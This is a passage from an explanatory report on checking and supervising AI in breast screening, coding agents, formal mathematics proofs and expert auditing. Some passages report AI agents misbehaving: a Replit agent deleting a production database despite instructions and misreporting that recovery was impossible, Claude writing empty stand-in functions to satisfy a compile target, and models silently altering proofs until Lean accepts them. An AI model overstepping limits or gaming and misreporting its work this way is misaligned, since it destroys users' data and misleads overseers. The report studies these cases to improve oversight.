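| A locked version | MASAI used Transpara 1.7.0 | Sometimes, but vendors often replace models |
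| Known outcomes | Biopsies and cancer registries supply them within a few years | Only where someone records what happened later |
| A human baseline | Programmes know how well double reading works | For a few tasks |
| A chosen threshold | A score of 10 brings in a second radiologist | Rarely, and its stated confidence is often unreliable |

A programme can trade radiologists' time against the risk of missed cancers simply by changing the threshold. If it sent mammograms scoring 9 as well as 10 to a second radiologist, it would roughly double the number of second readings. It could use old mammograms to estimate how many more cancers the extra readings would catch. A hospital has no comparable number to adjust for a chatbot's answers to patients.

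Screening software is a fixed version and gives repeatable outputs. *The future of AI in breast screening*, an interview published by Ireland's health service (HSE), calls it a common misconception that medical AI keeps learning as doctors use it. Some LLM vendors also let customers choose to keep a particular model for a time, but the same request may still produce different answers.

An organisation can bring a generative model closer to these conditions by giving it a narrower task. The Kenyan trials of GPT-4o tested one use, included a control group and recorded patients' outcomes. Utah's prescription renewals are also a single task, but the state has published agreement rates rather than patients' outcomes.

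### Other scanners, other women and new versions

Even a locked system can behave differently in a new place. MASAI used one company's scanners in one region of Sweden, where radiologists recall only about 2% of women. Its researchers did not record race or ethnicity, although up to 35% of the women in the target population had an immigrant background. The score also shifted slightly within the trial, putting 7.2% of mammograms in the top group instead of the expected 10% or so. As a result, a second radiologist read fewer women's mammograms than planned.

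PRAIM included five makes of scanner, which is reassuring about Vara's software but provides little evidence about Transpara. A programme that buys either could first run it on its own past mammograms, then track the share of mammograms that receives each score. A sudden change would reveal some problems within days, long before interval cancers appeared. A fault that affected only one kind of tumour could still go unnoticed for years.

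Updates raise the same problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of the system on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which radiologists had missed. Strictly speaking, MASAI's results apply only to the older version.

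PRAIM's software had ten updates during the study, three of which changed the AI models. The study's results are therefore an average over several systems. That reflects how hospitals use software, but it makes it harder for a hospital to predict how well the latest version will perform.

### Radiologists who follow a wrong score

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists, the least experienced most of all. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 40 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion after being shown suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and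 45.5%.

The experiment's 30% error rate was artificial, and wrong ratings in a laboratory harm no patients. The experiment also does not contradict the MASAI trial, which measured how radiologists and AI performed together. MASAI's results therefore already include any cancers that radiologists missed because of a falsely low score. The danger is greater if the AI gets worse after the trial, because radiologists who are used to a good system may accept its new mistakes.

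PRAIM contains a possible sign that labelling a mammogram normal makes radiologists less careful. Among mammograms labelled normal, radiologists found cancer in about one in 7,700 when at least one of them used Vara's viewer, and in about one in 4,300 when neither did. These rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could also explain the gap. In the AI group, the median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms labelled normal and 30 seconds for those without a label.

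The safety net avoids part of the problem by giving no output until the radiologist has decided, though other experiments suggest that answering first gives only limited protection. LLMs can mislead in the same way. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists worked with an LLM's risk estimates. In 19.4% of cases where the estimate was wrong but the trainees had still classified the image correctly, they changed the patient's care to follow the estimate.

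### Screening programmes in 2026

The United Kingdom began a larger trial, EDITH, on 23 November 2026. It will include about 660,000 women at some 30 centres and assign them to groups by clinic day, according to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. It will compare standard double reading with using AI in place of the second reader and with using AI to decide which mammograms need two readers. The researchers tested four AI systems for accuracy beforehand, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. They also plan to develop a method for monitoring the software after a national rollout, which would address some of the doubts about software updates.

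An earlier British study, published in March 2026, tested Google's AI as the second reader on 115,973 scans from 2015 and 2016. According to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*, the AI found more invasive cancers and flagged 25% of the interval cancers, but it disagreed with the first reader more often than a second human did, so a third expert had to settle more cases. These extra decisions reduce the time saved. Because the study used old scans, it also couldn't test whether radiologists would have accepted the AI's correct warnings.

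AI can also help decide who needs an MRI scan after a mammogram. In Sweden's ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI picked out women at high risk of cancer despite a clear mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that "early detection failure" was more than five times less common among those who then had an MRI. This supports offering MRI to the women the AI selects, but it doesn't show that the AI could replace the radiologists who read the mammograms.

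### Whether the last radiologist can go

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and radiologists made every decision to recall. The same rule applies in EDITH. The evidence supports using one radiologist instead of two for most mammograms, at least in programmes like Sweden's, but it does not yet support letting AI read mammograms without a radiologist.

The best argument for leaving mammograms that AI labels normal unread comes from PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read them, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard double reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Readers found 20 cancers among the AI group's 154,891 normal-labelled mammograms. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, two readings of each mammogram take about 3,400 hours, or roughly 170 hours per cancer found. The readings also led to 1,905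 recalls, nearly all of them false alarms.

But the calculation leaves out cancers that the AI labelled normal and both radiologists missed, and PRAIM has not yet published its data on interval cancers. The remaining radiologist also protects against a faulty update or a new scanner whose images the software misreads. A programme could keep some of that protection by having radiologists read a random sample of the mammograms that the AI labels normal.

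A randomised trial of leaving mammograms unread when AI labels them normal would be better evidence, but it would need a much stricter limit than MASAI's on the increase in interval cancers. Across both PRAIM groups, radiologists found 45 cancers in mammograms labelled normal, or about one for every 10,000 women screened. If all of these had instead become interval cancers, an interval cancer rate like Sweden's would rise by about 6%, well within MASAI's 20% limit. Researchers using that limit could therefore conclude that the change was safe even though one more woman in 10,000 had her cancer missed. Before such a trial begins, the screening programme would have to decide whether saving radiologists' time justifies missing those cancers.

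## Coding agents that act on real systems

A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands on a computer. Its mistakes can take effect before anyone has seen them, whereas in breast screening a radiologist still makes every decision to recall a woman. Users of a coding agent therefore have to decide what it may do without approval, as well as how carefully to read what it writes.

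### How users limit an agent

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them.

One alternative to permission prompts is a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents the agent from taking dangerous actions outside it. Sandboxes are safe but take work to maintain, because the user has to configure each new ability the agent needs. Users can also turn off all permission prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. The company presents its "auto mode" as a safer way to skip the prompts.

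Version control programs such as Git record successive versions of a project's files, so a user can undo an agent's changes. Teams usually also submit new code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the main version. But Git can restore only what someone has saved in it, so it cannot recall a sent email or bring back a deleted customer database.

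The same approval rule doesn't suit every action, because some mistakes cost far more than others. Suppose that approving an action takes ten seconds of a programmer's time, worth 25 cents, and that one action in 1,000 is harmful. If the programmer catches 80% of the harmful actions, approval is worthwhile when the average harmful action costs more than about $310. If fatigue lowers the detection rate to 10%, the threshold rises to $2,500. Both figures are usually much higher than the cost of undoing a bad edit and much lower than the cost of losing a company's live data.

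### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how much freedom people give agents, using millions of interactions from Claude Code and from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the interactions because the researchers could not read them for privacy reasons. The median "turn", from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds.

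People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' trust would be calibrated if they had learned which jobs the agent does well and when it tends to fail.

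The same figures could also reflect complacency. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Only 32% of interruptions were to correct Claude or supply missing technical context. If that share also holds for experienced users, they do this in about three turns out of 100. Many other interruptions were unrelated to catching errors, such as when Claude was slow or the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions. Some people whose agents caused damage may have stopped using them before reaching 750 sessions.

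Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats more interruptions by customers as a sign of active monitoring and fewer interventions by staff as a sign of progress. Both interpretations may be right, but they show that the number of interventions is a poor measure of supervision. A better measure would be the share of harmful actions that users stop, which researchers could estimate by planting such actions in a test environment.

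Supervision was also less common on harder work. People were involved in 87% of the simplest actions by customers' agents, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in looser rules, but approval fatigue supports its argument. The argument is much weaker for irreversible actions, which made up only 0.8% of the total. An agent that asked for approval only before those would ask about once every 125 actions, rarely enough for a person to read each request properly. But the agent, or a program monitoring it, would have to recognise an irreversible action before the agent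 took it.

### A million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner had copies of Claude translate Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

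*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used an Anthropic model to port 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account also promotes his employer's product. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the same work. At Anthropic's public prices, using the model would have cost around $165,000.

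He first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning. Ghafouri's experiment with clinical agents gives some support for withholding it, since AI judges became worse at noticing some errors after seeing an agent's explanation.

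At the peak, about 64 agents were working at once, and they soon interfered with each other's work. About two minutes into the full run, one agent used a Git command that sets unfinished changes aside, and another used one that discards them. Sumner banned these commands in the instructions and divided the agents among four separate working copies of the project. Later, some tests threatened to exhaust the machine's resources. He decided that instructions were not enough to prevent this and had the operating system limit how much memory and processing power the tests could use. The machine still crashed several times.

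Sumner mostly supervised the process and changed the instructions when the results looked wrong. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some functions with stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewing agents to reject code that needed a long comment to justify a workaround, and the problem stopped within hours.

He also read much of the code himself, but nobody could have read all of it in 11 days. The final change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading one line per second without a break would take about 280 hours, and 11 days is 264 hours.

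### What Bun's tests could and could not check

The project relied on tests that existed before it began. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a language related to JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, there were 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Willison (2026) calls the tests a crucial factor, because they specified how the new version had to behave. When a test failed, the agents could detect that something was wrong without anyone having to read the code.

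Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that he deleted and skipped none of the tests, and that he checked they were running. The check was sensible because the agents had already met one target by writing empty functions.

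Tests cannot detect errors in situations that nobody thought to test. By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, though this rate includes only the faults people had found.

Most of the bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary line of code was inside a debugging check. Zig always ran the line, but Rust removes such checks from the version users receive, so the feature worked for developers and broke for some users. A person comparing the two versions could easily have missed it. In another case, Claude had left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed.

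Rust's own checks also have gaps. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler relies on the programmer to handle memory correctly. Soon after the merge, a user reported a memory fault in a function that should have been marked "unsafe" but wasn't, according to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a short summary of the report.

The first stable release in Rust, *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August. Two weeks later, the release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed at least 14 fixes for things that had worked before version 1.4. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less had been timing out too early. The notes do not separate faults in the translation from faults in the many features added alongside it, so the number of translation errors is unclear.

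Sumner nonetheless judges the new version favourably. He counts 128 old bugs that it fixes and reports that Claude Code had been running on it since June with hardly anyone noticing. Willison found evidence of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on the Rust version, found it more reliable than the old one for its purposes, but warned that the unsafe code still needed auditing and the translated code needed review.

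Bun is therefore good evidence that agents can do a very large job when an existing program defines the correct behavior and thousands of tests can check it. It is much weaker evidence about new features, because someone first has to decide what a new feature should do, and an agent that writes both the code and its tests may put the same misunderstanding into both.

### When code arrives faster than people can review it

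Most software teams rely on a colleague to review new code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

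Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably accounts for only part of this. The researchers' main estimate of its effect, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is an increase of about 46%, and some of their other methods give much smaller figures. Developers do not seem to have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

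The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, these percentages imply roughly the following numbers.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
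|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many went through with no human review. The middle row does not prove that reviewers were careless, since someone may read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment. Still, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month, as one would expect if reviewers had run out of time.

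Code quality showed no large decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than the same developer's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size.

This is reassuring about obvious faults, but He and colleagues stress that their measures miss many defects, outages, and code that will be hard to maintain. Someone has to notice a fault before they can undo it, and fewer people were checking. In the researchers' model, bug fixes per developer grew by 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 for pull requests overall. The data cannot show whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new AI-written ones. The company could learn more by having experienced engineers thoroughly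 read a random sample of the code that no person had reviewed.

Code written with AI often goes without review by a second person in other settings too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers, and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for most of it. Comments per line of code fell for all kinds of pull requests, including those with no sign of AI.

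### A deleted production database

Better code review would not have prevented one of the best-known accidents with a coding agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts and runs its customers' programs. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted his production database, which held the app's live data, even though he had told it to make no further changes. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

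Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and said this should never have been possible. The agent had permission to change the live database while it was still building and testing the app. Nothing in the system enforced Lemkin's instruction not to make changes. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, so an agent's mistake during development would damage only test data.

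Sumner had the same problem when his agents discarded each other's work, but he lost little because he was only minutes into the run. Both cases suggest giving an agent only the access its current task needs, a rule security engineers call least privilege. An agent fixing a web page's layout does not need the password to the customer database. Lemkin's experience also suggests keeping backups that the agent cannot reach, and not relying on the agent to report whether they work.

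### Skill and authority

An agent can be very good at a job and still exceed its authority, meaning the access and methods its user has allowed. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up a slow report without touching the live database. If the agent reorganises that database to speed up the report, a test that measures only the report's speed will count this as a success. Time horizons have the same limitation if they are based only on whether a model finished the task.

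A developer might also hold back a new model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. Making the model more capable would not necessarily solve this problem. Greater skill can prevent accidents caused by misunderstanding a command, but it can also give an agent more ways around an obstacle that its user put there on purpose.

Agents sometimes stop to check what they are allowed to do. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. This helps only when the agent recognises that it needs permission. Lemkin's agent did not stop to ask, even though it had been clearly told to make no changes.

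A company choosing an agent could therefore record successes and unauthorised actions separately, and count a run as a failure if the agent exceeded its authority, even if the result was correct. Even if an agent exceeded its authority in only one session out of 1,000, a company whose 500 developers each ran ten sessions a day would have about five violations a day. Most might be harmless, but the company would need technical limits to stop any of them from reaching its live data.

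## AI proofs in mathematics and the software that checks them

The tests that guided the translation of Bun could find errors only in situations that someone thought to test. A mathematical proof has to hold in every case, and software can check it step by step. People can therefore use a proof from a system they don't trust if it is written in a form the software can read. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and fewer than half of the main results came with a proof in that form.

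### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking mathematics in a formal language. In Lean, the one OpenAI used, a theorem has a formal statement of its assumptions and claim, and a formal proof that gives the steps. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the assumptions, earlier theorems or basic axioms by fixed rules of logic. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

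Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a short example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In Lean, its formal statement could be:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1
```

The brackets hold the assumptions, that x is a real number and is at least −1. The claim comes after the last colon. A valid proof needs only four steps:

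1. x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x + 1)(x − 1)².
2. x + 1 is not negative, because x is at least −1.
3. (x − 1)² is not negative, because it is a square.
4. The product of two numbers that are not negative is not negative.

Suppose that a chatbot gets the first step wrong and writes (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. At x = 0, the original expression is 1 and the chatbot's version is −1, so they are not equal. No valid steps can prove a false equation, so the kernel rejects the proof.

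It therefore doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. If a model submits a thousand bad proofs and the kernel accepts the next one, that proof is as sound as one by a great mathematician. The kernel catches practically all invalid proofs and takes little computing power to run. One project listed on Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, accepts contributions from AI agents on this basis, and its developers write that "a careless or even adversarial agent cannot poison the library".

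An author can get around Lean's check by writing the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof or by adding a convenient axiom, but both are easy to find because Lean can list everything a theorem depends on. The kernel could also have a bug, though anyone worried about an important result can run the proof through one of the independent checkers that programmers have written for Lean.

### When the formal statement is wrong

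The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two. They might write that for every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with (p − q)² ≤ 4. This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0. The condition then holds for any two primes with p smaller than q. The kernel would accept a proof that used only Euclid's result that there are infinitely many primes, and the author could mistakenly announce a proof of the conjecture.

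Experts often make similar mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from a leading journal. People wrote and reviewed the formal statements by hand, and AI models then found mistakes in 11 of them. In seven others, the formal statement matched the journal article, but the article had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team fixed the mistakes before publishing the dataset, and nobody has reported another since.

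A larger collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 formal statements in early October and had accepted 511 corrections, or about one for every seven statements. By the same date, one AI system had written accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems. Formal proofs are getting much easier to produce, so more of the remaining risk lies in errors in the formal statements.

### The 722 manuscripts

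OpenAI released the manuscripts on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that some of the results without Lean proofs could have problems. OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, came with a Lean proof of every result,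 and the company took responsibility for their correctness.

A manuscript's Lean files may cover less than its main result. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of the families and labelled 19 as having a formal version of the main result. It labelled another five as having a formal version only of a companion result or supporting lemmas. These labels describe what is in OpenAI's repository and do not show that anyone ran the files through Lean.

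The first errors emerged within a day of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised another 14, leaving 719, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The withdrawals and revisions affected about 2% of the collection, but nobody could have read most of it by then. Infobae reported in late November that more manuscripts had needed correction because flaws invalidated their conclusions.

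There appears to be no public list of the results that mathematicians have confirmed. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group stressed that its involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

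Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. This seems reasonable, because without the failures outsiders cannot tell how often the model wrote a convincing proof that turned out to be wrong, and so cannot judge how suspicious to be of the 216.

### Reviewing proofs without Lean

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI tool that reviews ordinary written proofs without a proof assistant. It found a mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints about central problems. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's own review had missed. The preprints may not all belong to the October release. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), their main conclusions survived revision.

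So a paper can contain errors and still reach the right conclusion, which supports Sutherland's guess that most of the results are fixable. The developers benefit from showing that their tool finds what others miss, but the experts' confirmation makes these findings more credible.

According to the same notes, twelve rounds of checks by leading AI models missed an error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. OSVerify then found the error. If each round had independently had even a 50% chance of catching it, all twelve would have missed it only about once in 4,000 attempts. The rounds evidently shared a weakness, much as the two models in Shi and colleagues' experiments tended to fail on the same questions. OSVerify may also have weaknesses, and a proof that passes it has no guarantee like the kernel's.

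### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's best-known mathematical claim came a month before the 722 manuscripts and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time.

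OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution in which a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while the total energy stays finite. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents working at once and reached the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version.

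The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the Lean code, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word for the theorem. Running the code does not check the accompanying paper, though. Bastounis and colleagues compared the code with the paper and found that they contain different proofs.

One example is Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result in the paper. It bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker because it assumes more. A mathematician who used the lemma as the paper states it would be relying on something that the kernel never checked. The paper and the Lean code also differ in a bound on the effects of pressure and in the argument for that bound.

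The same thing happened with the cubic when Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a proof with the wrong factorisation and asked for it in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the right factorisation. The theorem was true, but the proof the user had submitted was still wrong. An AI system that keeps trying until the kernel accepts its code can repair an argument without telling anyone.

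The team does not claim that the paper is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

As of November 2026, the theorem is probably true, and mathematicians are still trying to follow the written proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has called the problem "apparently" solved but still has a long review to complete. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. There is also a dispute about credit, which checking the proof in Lean cannot settle. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which the company denies.

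### Who relies on whom

Most people who believe the Navier–Stokes result have not read any of it and rely on journalists, who rely on mathematicians. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have found the 166-page manuscript very hard to read. Much of the mathematicians' confidence therefore comes from the Lean version.

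That confidence depends on a smaller group of people who know both Lean and the equations well enough to compare the formal statement with the official problem. They have to check, for example, that the definition of a smooth force excludes forces that would make the problem easy. They do not need to follow the proof, because the kernel checks it.

This is a good arrangement for delegated trust, because anyone with the skill can repeat the check. Outsiders have much less evidence for another of OpenAI's claims. In late October, the company said that its model had made progress on the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Until then, everyone else has to rely on the physicists and the company.

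OpenAI was more open about a third result. It announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and published the text and a Lean version. According to Inc. Russia, three specialists will examine it, including two who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. They know enough to judge the formal statement and have little obvious reason to want the disproof to succeed.

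### What is left for people to do

The kernel saves people a lot of work. OpenAI's ten August results ran to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), but a reader who only wants to know whether they are true can read just the formal statements and the definitions behind them. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how long this takes. If it took an expert one working day per result, one person could check the 156 formalised results in about eight months. The other 216 have no Lean proofs, so someone must follow each argument in full, which would take one person 18 years at a month per result.

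AI can speed up some of this. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in Lemma 8.6, it found the missing derivative in under four minutes. But they had told it which lemma to examine, and they still had to confirm the answer.

Understanding a proof takes longer than establishing that the theorem is true, and mathematicians want proofs largely for the ideas in them. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI slop. Mathematicians who want to build on a proof's methods have to understand it, and Lean does not make that any faster. Someone who needs only the theorem, perhaps as a step in another proof, can ignore these complaints.

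### Proving that software is correct

Programmers have used proof assistants to check software for decades. The results are impressive, but the proofs take a lot of work. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took around 20 person-years. The team assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly.

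A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a compiler for C, and proved that its translation preserves what the program does. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested 11 C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. They found a few bugs in the parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. In the verified part, they found no wrong translations after about six years of computer time, although every other compiler they tested had such errors.

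AI could make these proofs much less work to produce, since models have become good at writing formal proofs. People would still need to write the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. That condition is easy to add for sorting, but a hospital's booking system might need thousands of conditions, and nobody would know whether any were missing.

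### Tasks that software cannot check exactly

Exact checking works when people can write down what counts as a correct answer and the software has everything it needs to test for it. Parts of many ordinary tasks can be checked this way. For example, a program can confirm that a rota gives nobody two shifts at once, or that splitting a ledger has preserved every entry and the total.

A diagnosis does not meet the second condition. Software could verify that a conclusion follows from the recorded symptoms and a medical guideline, but it cannot account for details the patient forgot to mention, such as the sudden start of the headache in the Oxford trial.

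Legal arguments are hard for software to check, mainly because they depend on words such as "reasonable", and lawyers disagree about how these apply until a judge decides. A program can check the citations and quotations, but not whether the cases support the argument. Similarly, software can compare every figure and quotation in a news summary with the original article, but two good editors may disagree about which facts a short summary must include.

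Bastounis and colleagues offer a proof that no general method can always resolve the ambiguities in written mathematics and translate it faithfully into formal language. In their analysis, this is harder than the halting problem, the impossible task of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. The result applies to methods that must work on every possible text, so it does not rule out translating most ordinary papers well. But someone still has to judge whether a particular translation is faithful, and language outside mathematics is usually much less precise.

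The partial checks are still worth running because they take little effort and leave people more time to check the rest. But they could create false confidence. If a company labels a news summary "verified" because its quotations match the source, readers may assume that someone has also checked whether it is fair, just as readers of the Navier–Stokes paper could easily assume that Lean had checked every lemma in it.

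## Expert groups that assess AI for other people

Most people cannot judge an AI system themselves, so they have to rely on someone who can. Similarly, most people who believe OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result rely on a few mathematicians to check its formal statement. Philosophers wrote about this kind of reliance decades before chatbots. Journalists have since tested AI assistants for the public, and California and Illinois have passed laws about AI auditors.

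### Choosing whom to believe

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that relying on an expert can be more rational than thinking for oneself. He claimed that if a patient has good reason to believe that her doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, she has good reason to believe the diagnosis, even if she couldn't follow the doctor's reasoning. She would probably get a worse answer by working it out alone.

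Experts depend on each other in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If relying on other people's work were irrational, even those 99 people would have no right to believe their own result.

This seems right, but it helps the patient only if she has good reason to think the doctor is competent and honest. A vendor's claim that experts have approved its chatbot gives her little reason to think so. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

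| Evidence | What a novice can ask | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
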